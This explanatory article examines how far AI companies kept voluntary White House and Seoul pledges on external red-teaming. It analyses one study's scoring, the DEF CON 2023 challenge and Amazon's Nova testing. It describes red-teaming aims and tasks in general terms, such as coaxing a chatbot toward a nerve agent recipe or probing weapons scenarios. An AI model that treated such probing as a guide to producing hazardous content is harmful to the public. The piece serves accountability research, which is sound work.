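# Measuring whether AI companies kept their voluntary pledges on external testing

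## What the companies promised and what a measurement must decide

In July 2023 seven American AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would help search their most powerful models for dangers. Nine more companies had made the same promise by July 2024. In May 2024 sixteen companies, nine of which had already signed the American pledge, made a related promise to the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea. All these pledges are voluntary, and they carry no penalties, set no pass mark and name no inspector. Academics, journalists and campaign groups have therefore tried to work out who kept them. Their answers differ, sometimes about the same company, and much of the disagreement comes from questions the drafters left open.

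### Red-teaming, external testing and frontier models

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines red-teaming as testing a system "by methodically probing it as an adversary would". For example, a red-teamer might pose as a chemistry student and spend an hour asking a chatbot innocent-looking questions to try to get the recipe for a nerve agent. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) sketches the history of the practice, which began in military war games and spread to computer security and then to AI. Red-teamers can test the model alone, which is the trained network that turns a prompt into an answer, or the whole product, including its filters, tools and links to other software. Microsoft's red team, which describes its work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), attacks whole products.

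Evaluation is a broader term than red-teaming and covers any structured measurement of what a model can do or how safely it behaves, including fixed sets of questions with no adversary. External testing is red-teaming or evaluation by people who do not work for the model's developer. Outsiders bring knowledge that a software company may lack, such as virology, and they have less to lose if a launch is delayed.

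A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. In mid-2023, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Each pledge sets a different threshold for which models it covers.

People who do red-teaming for a living disagree about what it is. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), workers at firms hired to test other companies' systems described it as playing the malicious hacker to find security flaws, while a risk-management expert likened it to content moderators' work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed recent industry cases and the research literature and concluded that the term still had no settled, precise meaning. So a company can report "red-teaming" in good faith and mean something much narrower than its readers assume.

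### The White House commitments

*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet dated 21 July 2023 and reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined last, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

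There are eight commitments, and the first concerns testing. Its heading, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits companies to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". The paragraph below the heading is more specific about outsiders. Companies commit to "developing a multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime", one "including drawing on independent domain experts", and they owe it "for all major public releases of new models within scope". They also promise "significant attention" to five areas:

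- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of a model's interaction with other systems and its use of tools
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The wording is specific about coverage ("all") but vague about nearly everything else. A company could be "developing" a regime without having one, and "drawing on" experts could mean anything from a phone call to a month in the laboratory.

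A scorer who works from the fact sheets grades a stricter promise than one who works from the commitment itself. In both fact sheets, the companies commit to testing "before their release", "carried out in part by independent experts", but the commitment sets no such deadline. The preamble to the July text goes further and describes a duty to submit to external testing and make the results public, though it is not part of the numbered list of commitments.

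The numbered list does include publication. Under the first commitment, companies agree to disclose their red-teaming procedures in transparency reports, and under the sixth, those reports should include the results of adversarial testing. A company that tested a model within scope but published nothing about it would have broken its promise to publish, even though it kept its promise to test.

The models in scope changed between the first wave and the second. Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the drafters named GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as that frontier. Within three days of the announcement, CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, compared this clause with the broad promise in the fact sheet. Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting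 New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, considered the explicit focus on frontier models one of the announcement's notable features.

In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead compared new models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". The July clause excluded a model that only equalled GPT-4, and a company that always trailed the leader might never release a model the pledge covered. The September clause covers any model that improves on its own company's previous best, however far that company is behind the leaders.

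The word "current" in the July clause is also ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, nearly every leading model of the next two years qualifies. If it refers to the time of each model's release, only models that surpass all existing ones qualify. It is also unclear from the two texts whether the September clause replaced the July one for the first seven companies, and the White House announced Apple's signature without specifying a version.

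The September version also softened the first commitment in two places. Red-teaming should now be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations, and companies should consider the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A maker of image-editing software could reasonably skip radiological weapons, but it could also decide for itself which risks were relevant.

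Companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI, which built on them, did not survive the change of administration, but its rescission did not undo the companies' promises, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

### The Seoul commitments

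On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names them. Nine had already signed the White House pledge: OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, Inflection AI, Cohere and IBM. The other seven were Mistral AI, xAI, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the added companies as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai. This brings the total to twenty, which matches the count in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a model-testing nonprofit. Ten of the twenty also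 signed the White House pledge. Apple signed only the White House pledge and xAI only the Seoul one, so a ranking of companies on one pledge cannot simply be reused for the other.

At Seoul, the companies mainly pledged to publish safety frameworks, documents stating which severe risks a company would refuse to take and how it would check for them. The full text, which the archive reproduces as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), mentions outside testers in four places.

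The opening section lists "internal and external red-teaming" for "severe and novel threats" among the current best practices that signatories commit to implement. This is narrower than the American wording, which also covers bias and discrimination. Under paragraph I, risk assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", for example from "independent third-party evaluators" or home governments. In paragraph VII, signatories promise to be publicly transparent about all this, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing risks.

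Because of the words "if at all," a company that gave no outsider access to its model, and said so, would satisfy paragraph VIII but fall short of the best practice in the opening section. Two scorers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about that company, each correctly citing the same document.

The Seoul text again has a different scope, covering highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. It therefore includes a model that only matches the most advanced one, which the July 2023 pledge does not.

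### What a scorer has to decide

To judge whether a company kept its word, a scorer must first choose which models to check. "All major public releases" implies checking every one, which is slow, and the text doesn't define "major". Wang and colleagues instead scored one flagship model per company, the one they judged most prominent or capable. They argued that the July text named several companies' flagships and that the September text was about each company's most advanced model. The choice is defensible, and they acknowledge that other models may also be in scope, but it lets a company release a second major model with no outside testing and keep the same score. Some signatories largely do not develop models. If one of them builds a product on another company's model, the scorer must decide whether the supplier's testing counts.

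Anyone measuring compliance must also define "external". Employees of a contracted testing firm don't work directly for the developer, but the developer pays the firm and may control what they publish. A government institute has no such tie. *Reality Check* (2025) describes public red-teaming, in which ordinary people attack a system under controlled conditions, as a complement to expert work. These volunteers are clearly external, but most are not "domain experts". "Independent" is also ambiguous, because it could mean only that testers are employed elsewhere, or it could mean that they are free to publish unfavorable results.

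The texts of the pledges do not specify how much testing is enough. Wang and colleagues ask how much red-teaming the White House wanted, and find that none of the eight commitments defines satisfactory conduct. A workable standard would need the kind of facts that *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists for disclosure under the Seoul commitments: which outside bodies a company has contracted, what resources and support they have, and how many weeks or months they get. With those facts, a scorer could tell a serious exercise from a token one. Feffer and colleagues offer a set of questions for planning such exercises, and warn that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

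A measurement must also decide whether testing counts as pre-deployment only if it finishes before users get the model. The White House fact sheets suggest this strict reading, but the commitment itself does not. At Seoul, companies promised to assess risks before deployment, but not that outside testers would finish by then. The version tested matters too, since a developer may give testers an early version and keep training it for weeks. An earlier promise shows that more precise wording was possible. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, several developers agreed to let one named body, the UK's AI Safety Institute, test their models before deployment.

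The remaining issue is proof. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* pointed out in July 2023 that the commitments lacked any detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Without an auditor, a scorer has to decide whose account to accept, and can easily confuse conduct, disclosure and corroboration. Conduct is what the company did: whether outsiders tested the model, for how long and with what access. Disclosure is what the company told the public about it. Corroboration is evidence from someone else, such as a report by the testers themselves, that the testing took place.

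Most scorers want to know what companies did but can observe only what companies disclose. A company may test thoroughly and say nothing, perhaps because a contract or a security concern prevents it from talking. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a zero in their scheme as a failure to find sufficient public evidence, not as proof that a company did nothing. A company may also claim more than it did. Scorers can detect this only with corroborating evidence, and even a tester's report does not show whether the developer fixed what the testers found.

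### One company, scored several ways

Fernhill, an invented company, signed both pledges. In March it releases Fern 3, its best model so far, though weaker than the leading rival's. Eight testers from a security firm it hired spend two weeks attacking the model, from ten days before the release to four days after it. They try to make Fern 3 write malicious software but do not test for biological risks. The firm has signed a confidentiality agreement. With the model, Fernhill publishes a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, risks and tests. The card's only sentence about this testing is that outside experts red-teamed the model. In May Fernhill releases Fern 3 Mini, which is smaller and cheaper, and no outsider tests it.

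| Decision | Fernhill passes if the scorer | Fernhill fails if the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Which model | looks only at the flagship, Fern 3 | follows the fact sheet's broad promise and includes Mini |
| Who is external | accepts a paid contractor | requires testers who are free to publish |
| How much | accepts any genuine exercise | expects work on biological risk |
| When | asks whether testing began before release | asks whether it had finished |
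| What proves it | accepts the sentence in the system card | wants confirmation from the testers |

These five choices allow 32 combinations. If a pass requires a favourable answer on every line, Fernhill passes under only one of them. If a scorer applies the July 2023 scope with a moving frontier, Fern 3 does not beat the industry's best, so Fernhill had no obligation to score.

Suppose Fernhill's lawyers delete the sentence from the system card. The eight testers still did the same two weeks of work, but anyone scoring the company from its documents will change its pass to a fail. A competitor that hired no testers but printed the sentence would pass. Or suppose Fernhill releases the security firm from its confidentiality agreement, and the firm publishes a full account with dates. Fernhill now has the corroboration that the strictest scorer wanted. But the account also shows that the testing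 ended four days late and did not cover biology, so a scorer who had given Fernhill the benefit of the doubt on both points may withdraw the pass.

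## A study that scored sixteen signatories from their own documents

Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories on all eight White House commitments, using only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. They posted the results in August 2025 and revised them that September. Until then, the most complete check had come from MIT Technology Review, which questioned the first seven companies.

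### From eight commitments to 480 scores

The researchers first had to turn the White House's prose into questions that have answers. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question built on a phrase from the text. Red-teaming gets three: whether the company did internal red-teaming, whether it did external red-teaming, and whether its red-teaming covered all the risk areas in the pledge. The other 27 deal with:

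- information sharing with other companies and with governments (four)
- security of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model (three)
- rewards for outsiders who report flaws (two)
- watermarks and other marks of origin on AI-generated sound and images (four)
- public reporting on what a model can do and where it fails (seven)
- research on risks to society, including privacy and child protection (four)
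- AI for problems such as climate change, and education about AI (three)

The study scored each of sixteen companies on thirty yes-or-no questions, giving a 0 or a 1 for each, for 480 scores in all. The researchers took the format from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a 2023 scheme that grades AI developers on openness. They argue that narrow yes-or-no questions leave less room for a scorer's personal judgment, but concede that the format loses information. For example, a company can earn the same point whether outside experts spend an afternoon or six months with its model.

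The researchers took their questions from the White House text but had to write the criteria for passing themselves. To pass on internal red-teaming, a company must distinguish that work from external red-teaming, and the work must cover at least misuse, societal risks and national security. To pass on external red-teaming, it must describe what the external testers did, and to pass on coverage, its red-teaming must address every risk area on the pledge's list. The researchers developed these criteria during scoring, making them more precise wherever the scorers disagreed.

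The researchers also quoted the July 2023 wording of the red-teaming commitment for all sixteen companies, which is a harder test than the wording the September signatories agreed to. Stability AI, for example, gets a 0 for coverage, although the researchers scored it on Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator.

The researchers first collected each company's main documents, such as technical reports, model cards, blog posts and safety policies. Then, for each pairing of company and indicator, they used a script to query Perplexity, a search service that runs on a language model, for anything the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They checked each page it returned for relevance and used the tool only to supplement their own search. Finally, they compiled everything they had found for each pairing. They reviewed hundreds of documents and admit that they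 will have missed some, partly because companies take pages down or bury them several layers deep.

The script's question is worded in a way that encourages evidence in the company's favour. Its time window starts half a year before the first companies signed and more than eighteen months before Apple did, so a company can earn a point for something it was already doing before it signed.

Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Wang and colleagues argue that this is fair because every company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. For a few points, however, they cite the US standards agency NIST, including its list of the members of an AI safety consortium. The rule has a large effect on the scores for external testing because it excludes most of what the testers themselves might report. A developer's score would stay the same if a security firm published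 a detailed account of its work that the developer never mentioned, or complained that it had been given two days and a broken login.

### What a 0 and a 1 mean

A company scored 1 on a criterion if the researchers found company documents good enough to meet it, and 0 if they did not. Salesforce, Inflection, Stability AI and Palantir all scored 0 for internal red-teaming, but not all for the same reason. Salesforce reports 19 internal red-teaming exercises, and Inflection describes a safety team that pressure-tests its models, but the researchers found no evidence that either company's testing covered the required areas. Stability AI mentions red-teaming in a model card without separating the work of its staff from the work of outsiders. The researchers found no relevant evidence for Palantir.

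The researchers excuse some of the companies' silence, reasoning that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required them to publish anything. This is too generous for red-teaming, because the companies also promised disclosure in the first commitment.

A score of 1 can also be misleading. Where the text was vague, the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earns the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

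### How far the two scorers agreed

Two of the four researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. All four then discussed the other 117 and settled on a final score for each.

The percentage looks better than it is, because two people who answer yes-or-no questions will often agree by luck. Suppose each scorer gave a pass to about 53% of the pairs, which is close to the final share, but handed out the passes at random. Both would pass the same pair 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53) and both would fail it 22% of the time (0.47 × 0.47). They would agree on half the pairs without reading a single document. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the scorers covered:

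(0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

On this scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers do not report the value of about 0.5, which is calculated from their published figures. The calculation assumes that each scorer's pass rate before discussion was close to the final rate. The result would change little if one scorer was slightly stricter than the other.

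The 75.6% agreement rate also combines easy questions with hard ones. Every company passes the indicator for reporting what its model can do, and at least fourteen of the sixteen pass six others, so the scorers probably disagreed little on those. Only eight pass the indicator for external red-teaming. The researchers attribute the initial disagreements mainly to ambiguous wording and uneven documentation across companies, and both problems affect external red-teaming. Even at the average rate, the two scorers would have started with different answers on this indicator for about four of the sixteen companies. Such errors partly cancel out in a total of 30 scores, but not in one company's score on one indicator.

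### The totals, and which ones to use

OpenAI scores highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple scores lowest, with four (13.3%). The average score is about 53%.

Wang and colleagues give slightly different average scores in the published versions of the study. The average is 52% in the full text and in the abstract they supplied to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the shorter text, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI ethics, it is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results section.

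Most of the gap comes from Palantir. The prose of both versions gives the company 36.7%, or 11 points. But in the company-by-company list of reasons, the researchers also give Palantir all three points for model-weight security because, to their knowledge, it is not a frontier developer. That makes 14 points, or 46.7%. The 53.3% average is correct only if it includes those three points and one more for a September signatory, apparently Scale AI, that the list of reasons does not support. Microsoft's total is also inconsistent. The prose of the full version gives 83.3%, but the score table beside it and the list of reasons both add up to 73.3%, which is also the figure in the conference text.

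The figures below follow the list of reasons, so Palantir has 46.7%, Microsoft 73.3% and Scale AI 36.7%. These corrections bring the average to 53.1% but don't change any red-teaming score.

### Who passed on red-teaming

The companies earn 17 of 48 points on the three red-teaming indicators, an average of 35%. Seven companies pass on internal red-teaming, eight on external red-teaming, and only two, Anthropic and OpenAI, on full coverage of the risk areas.

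| Company | Signed | Internal | External | Full coverage | All 30 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI* | July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic* | July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 80.0% |
| Google* | July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft* | July 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73.3% |
| Amazon* | July 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 66.7% |
| Meta* | July 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 66.7% |
| IBM | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53.3% |
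| Nvidia | Sept. 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Salesforce | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Palantir | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 43.3% |
| Adobe | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Scale AI | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Stability AI | Sept. 2023 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.3% |

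*\* Member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, at the end of 2024.*

The overall scores in the last column are a poor guide to the results in the "External" column. Microsoft scores 73.3% overall but fails on external red-teaming, while Cohere scores 43.3% and passes. The eight companies that pass average 59% overall and the eight that fail average 47%, but the external red-teaming point itself accounts for more than a quarter of that gap. External red-teaming is one of 30 indicators, so it moves a total by 3.3 percentage points, and a company that did none could still score 96.7%.

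The total scores also depend on indicators unrelated to testing. The four on watermarks and provenance concern sound and images, and the researchers give all four points by default to companies whose flagship models produce neither. IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce, Palantir, Scale AI and Inflection each get these four default points, as many as Apple earns in total. Palantir gets seven of its 14 points by default, four for provenance and three for model weights. No company gets a red-teaming point by default, perhaps because the pledge covers "models or systems" and even a company that builds on other companies' models releases systems.

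The average score also depends on how the commitments are weighted. The number of indicators for each commitment depends on how many separable phrases it has in the White House text. Public reporting has seven indicators and red-teaming has three, so reporting counts for more than twice as much in the total. When Wang and colleagues weight the eight commitments equally, in a table in the full version, the mean across companies drops to 48%. Neither weighting reflects a judgement about which promises matter most.

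The researchers score coverage of the risk areas on a nearly all-or-nothing basis. Meta describes red-teaming on several kinds of risk, including weapons, but they found no evidence that it tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. For Microsoft, they examined what its red-teaming software covers and found self-replication missing. Both companies score 0 despite a fair amount of testing. OpenAI passes because the system card for its o1 model details external red-teaming in every area on the list.

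Three companies (Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI) pass on external red-teaming but fail on internal red-teaming. It seems unlikely that outsiders attacked their models while nobody on staff did, and documentation explains at least part of the pattern. Stability AI's account does not separate the two kinds of red-teaming. Scale AI red-teams other developers' models as a business, but the researchers give it no credit for that work because it doesn't test Scale AI's own product.

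The study scores some evidence about testing under commitments other than red-teaming. IBM fails all three red-teaming indicators but earns the public-reporting point for adversarial testing results, because the technical report on its Granite 3.0 models includes red-teaming results. Meta passes on internal and external red-teaming but fails on publishing results, because the model card for Llama 3.3 describes the methods but omits the results.

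The red-teaming columns also leave out testing by governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, then the federal body for AI testing, direct access to their models to assess risks. By most definitions that is external testing, but the researchers count it as information sharing with government, where these two companies are the only ones to pass. Both also pass on external red-teaming, so their scores there are unaffected, but the red-teaming columns don't show which companies had given a government access to their models.

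The scores also depend on which model or product the researchers chose to represent each company. For Microsoft they chose its own Phi-4 rather than the OpenAI models it also sells. For Google they chose Gemini 1.0, and for Salesforce XGen, whose technical report dates from 2023. For Palantir and Scale AI they chose products, AIP and Donovan, because the study treats these companies more as system builders than as model builders. All the scores stop at the end of 2024, so they don't cover later releases.

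### Early signatories and Forum members

Wang and colleagues report that two groups of companies scored higher than the rest. The seven that signed in July 2023 average 69.0% overall, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum average 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

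The July signatories lead the September signatories by 24 percentage points overall, but by only seven points on external red-teaming. The table shows passes on external red-teaming for four of the seven July signatories and four of the eight September signatories. If the scorers had failed Google, for example, the July group would have been behind. Forum members keep more of their advantage, with four of six passing compared with four of the ten other companies. These groups are also small, though, and one changed score would move the members' rate by 17 points.

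Internal red-teaming divides the companies far more sharply. All six Forum members pass, but Nvidia is the only one of the other ten that does. Grouped by signing date, six of the first seven signatories pass and one of the next eight does. So the companies with large AI laboratories stand out much more for documenting their own staff's testing than for documenting testing by outsiders.

The two comparisons largely overlap, since six of the seven July signatories belong to the Forum. Inflection, the exception, scored 36.7%, similar to the lower-scoring September companies. This suggests that the date of signing explains little by itself. Wang and colleagues also lean towards this view. They acknowledge that the July group had slightly longer to publish documents, but all fifteen companies had at least fifteen months, and they think a more likely explanation is that the July group's business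 already fitted the commitments.

The Forum's lead comes partly from the scoring method. Companies earn points on the information-sharing indicators for exchanging safety information with one another and for belonging to a body that circulates information about risks, and the researchers accept Forum membership as evidence of both. This adds 6.7 percentage points to each member's score, out of a gap of about 34. The Forum also publishes technical reports partly meant to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, so its members may be better at writing the documents that scorers look for.

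### What the researchers recommend

Wang and colleagues think most of the problems came from how the White House designed the pledge, and they make three recommendations to governments.

The study recommends that each commitment state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has reached it. It suggests putting the detail in an appendix so that the public text can stay short and readable. For external red-teaming, a one-page appendix could settle most of the choices that a scorer now has to make alone.

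They also recommend writing commitments either for individual companies or for a particular layer of the supply chain, and naming the companies in that layer. The White House asked all sixteen for essentially the same things, though some train frontier models and others mostly build on models they buy. The researchers gave Palantir three default points to work around this problem. A later White House pledge, the 2024 commitments against image-based sexual abuse, already does some of this tailoring by giving Meta and Microsoft different duties to match the platforms they run.

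Finally, the researchers recommend making commitments publicly verifiable. For example, a company could publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did under each commitment. They particularly want such reports to show what changed because of the pledge, which their own scores cannot measure. They see a promising start in a web page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, but they add that the page doesn't prove Anthropic has met those commitments.

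The researchers found eight companies that had discussed their own compliance with the pledge, and sometimes disagreed with their claims. Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with governments and other companies, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond what was already public. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders who find flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

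A mandatory report in the same style would raise some scores from zero to one without giving readers any better reason to believe them. Wang and colleagues ask for regular, verifiable disclosures, but the six-month report in their example would still come from the company. For external testing, one easy addition would be to name the testers and leave them free to confirm or dispute the company's account of their work.

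## What the study accepted as external red-teaming

Eight of the sixteen signatories meet the study's standard for external red-teaming, four of them solely because they took part in one public event in Las Vegas in August 2023. Five of the companies that fail had told the public that outsiders red-teamed their AI. IBM, for example, partnered with an outside firm to attack its Granite models, but Wang and colleagues gave IBM a 0 because it did not explain how the firm carried out the attacks.

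### The criterion and the sixteen decisions

The researchers required a company to describe what the external team did and to have held a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming, separate from testing by its own staff. They did not count bug bounties, which are standing offers to reward outsiders who report flaws. They quote the pledge's promise to test "all major public releases", but did not require companies to show that they had done so.

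IBM, Inflection, Apple and Salesforce all failed because they gave too little detail. Inflection mentioned commissioning outside experts but did not describe their work. Apple described red-teaming projects with internal and external participants, but the researchers did not consider this a detailed regime. Salesforce reported two external exercises, but the researchers could not tell whether these were organised operations.

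Adobe works with outside security researchers, partly through a bug bounty that covers its Firefly image generator, but the study's rule on bounties excludes this. Microsoft reported building external red-teaming capacity but did not make clear whether outside experts had attacked its models. The study's researchers recorded no relevant evidence for Palantir or Amazon, which is a mistake in Amazon's case.

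Among the companies that pass, Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts, Google with a small set of independent groups, and Meta with external experts. All three also took part in the Las Vegas event. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI pass because of the event alone. OpenAI is the only company that passes without the event. It passes because it launched a network of outside experts to inform its risk assessments.

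OpenAI's pass seems inconsistent with Microsoft's failure. OpenAI passed for launching a network, which builds capacity, as Microsoft's work did, but doesn't show that anyone tested a model. The score is still right, because the o1 system card, which earned OpenAI its point for coverage of risks, describes outside testing. Google's pass isn't fully explained either, because the criterion asks for a structured exercise and Google describes its independent groups' red-teaming as "unstructured".

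The evidence for the Las Vegas event also fits poorly with the study's rule that only a company's own publications count. For the four companies that pass on the event alone, the researchers cite a single 2023 source by "Intelligence", apparently short for Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers. If so, these companies got their points from another organisation's account of what they did. IBM, by contrast, lost its point because the account it published was too short.

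### The Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge

The Challenge took place at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference, on the weekend of 12 August 2023 (Crouse, *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2023). Three groups organised it: SeedAI, a nonprofit; AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists; and Humane Intelligence, which supplies specialist staff to AI companies. According to their press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire), 2,244 people, including 220 community college students, held 17,469 conversations with the models over two and a half days.

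Each participant sat at a laptop for 50 minutes and attempted as many of 21 tasks as possible, in random order. The tasks included getting the model to make a calculation error, to insist that an invented sea or mountain range existed, and to assert that some group of people was worth less than others. Independent judges reviewed the successful attacks and awarded points, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics card worth about $4,500.

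The models came from eight developers: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. All except Hugging Face signed the White House commitments. The organisers did not list the model versions in their release.

Scale AI is missing from that list because it built the platform on which participants reached the other companies' models. The researchers still gave it a point for taking part. They had denied it credit for red-teaming other developers' models, and by the same reasoning it should not get this point, because outsiders were not attacking Scale AI's own model. The organisers also credit Microsoft with "participation", without explaining what it did, but the researchers failed Microsoft. If taking part is enough, Microsoft arguably should pass too.

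It is also hard to say why the Challenge counts when a bug bounty does not, since in both, outsiders look for flaws and can win rewards. The best answer is that the Challenge existed only for red-teaming and had set tasks, judges and a timetable, so it meets the "structured, organized" part of the criterion better than an open-ended offer of rewards. It fits the pledge's mention of "independent domain experts" less well, because the organisers took pride in bringing in people whom technology companies usually leave out. The Challenge was also not fully independent, because Humane Intelligence designed the tasks in equal partnership with the AI companies, the White House and civil society groups.

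The amount of testing was respectable. If each participant had one 50-minute session, they tested for a total of 1,870 hours. That is about 234 hours per developer if the sessions were evenly spread, or close to six working weeks for one person. But most of that time went into short attempts by people new to the tasks, and conversations averaged about nine messages.

### Whether one event can cover every release

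The best argument for counting the Challenge comes from the White House. It had announced the event in May 2023, two months before the first companies signed, and its science office helped the organisers with the design. Mislove (2023) wrote in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, a post on that office's site, that the event "aligns with" the voluntary commitments, including the one on testing by independent experts. He added that the organisers would share the results with the companies so that the companies could improve their models. A scorer could reasonably take this as a strong hint of what the government had in mind.

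Unlike private contracts, a public event also lets outsiders see a model's weaknesses without relying on its developer's account. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* includes the argument that behind closed doors, a model's creators both define its capabilities and test them. In Las Vegas, thousands of strangers saw for themselves that models from companies such as Cohere were open to attack.

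But aligning with a pledge is less than fulfilling it, and Mislove also wrote that these systems need continuous testing. The August 2023 event could not have tested the current flagship of any signatory whose models took part, because none of those seven flagships existed yet. The oldest, Google's Gemini 1.0, appeared in December 2023. Cohere's Command R+, Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion 3.5 all came out in 2024.

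The four companies that pass only because they took part in the Challenge all signed the pledge in September 2023, a month after the event. They therefore earned their points for something they did before they signed.

The event covered only text models, according to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), but the Stability AI flagship that the researchers scored generates images. The same article reports that researchers at Humane Intelligence, who helped run the Challenge, do not regard public red-teaming as a catch-all or a substitute for other measures.

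The tasks also covered a narrower range of subjects than the pledge. The organisers built them around the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles on protecting the public from harmful automated systems. The tasks they highlight in their release match the pledge's fifth risk area, societal risks, much more closely than its concerns about weapons or self-replicating models.

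AI Village changed the task for its second challenge. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge*, a prizewinner explains that the organisers had moved beyond one-off tricks and asked entrants to find major flaws in a language model.

The one-weekend Challenge can therefore count as part of a "multi-faceted" regime, as it does for Anthropic, Google and Meta, but not as a regime on its own. If the Challenge is excluded, the number of passes falls from eight to four.

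### Amazon's missing point

The researchers wrote that they had found no relevant evidence of external red-teaming at Amazon. Later in the same list of reasons, they wrote that Amazon reports using external red-teaming but does not report the results. For the second claim, they cited the technical report on Nova, the model family they chose as Amazon's flagship. According to Built In's *What Is Amazon Nova?*, Amazon unveiled Nova in December 2024, so the report falls just inside the study's cut-off at the end of that year.

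In the report, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, Amazon (2025) has a separate section on external red-teaming, which it opens by invoking its commitment to the White House. It names four outside groups and describes what each did:

- ActiveFence, a content-safety firm, wrote more than 9,700 adversarial prompts in 20 categories.
- Deloitte's biology team put 30 questions to the model about knowledge useful for biological weapons, then probed further wherever the first answers looked worrying.
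- The Gomes Group, a chemistry laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, tested the model on 39 hazardous chemicals and tried out scenarios for buying and remotely mixing ingredients.
- Nemesys Insights assigned eight experts to two teams. Over a six-hour planning cycle, they worked on scenarios in which terrorists or smugglers obtain radioactive cobalt or highly enriched uranium.

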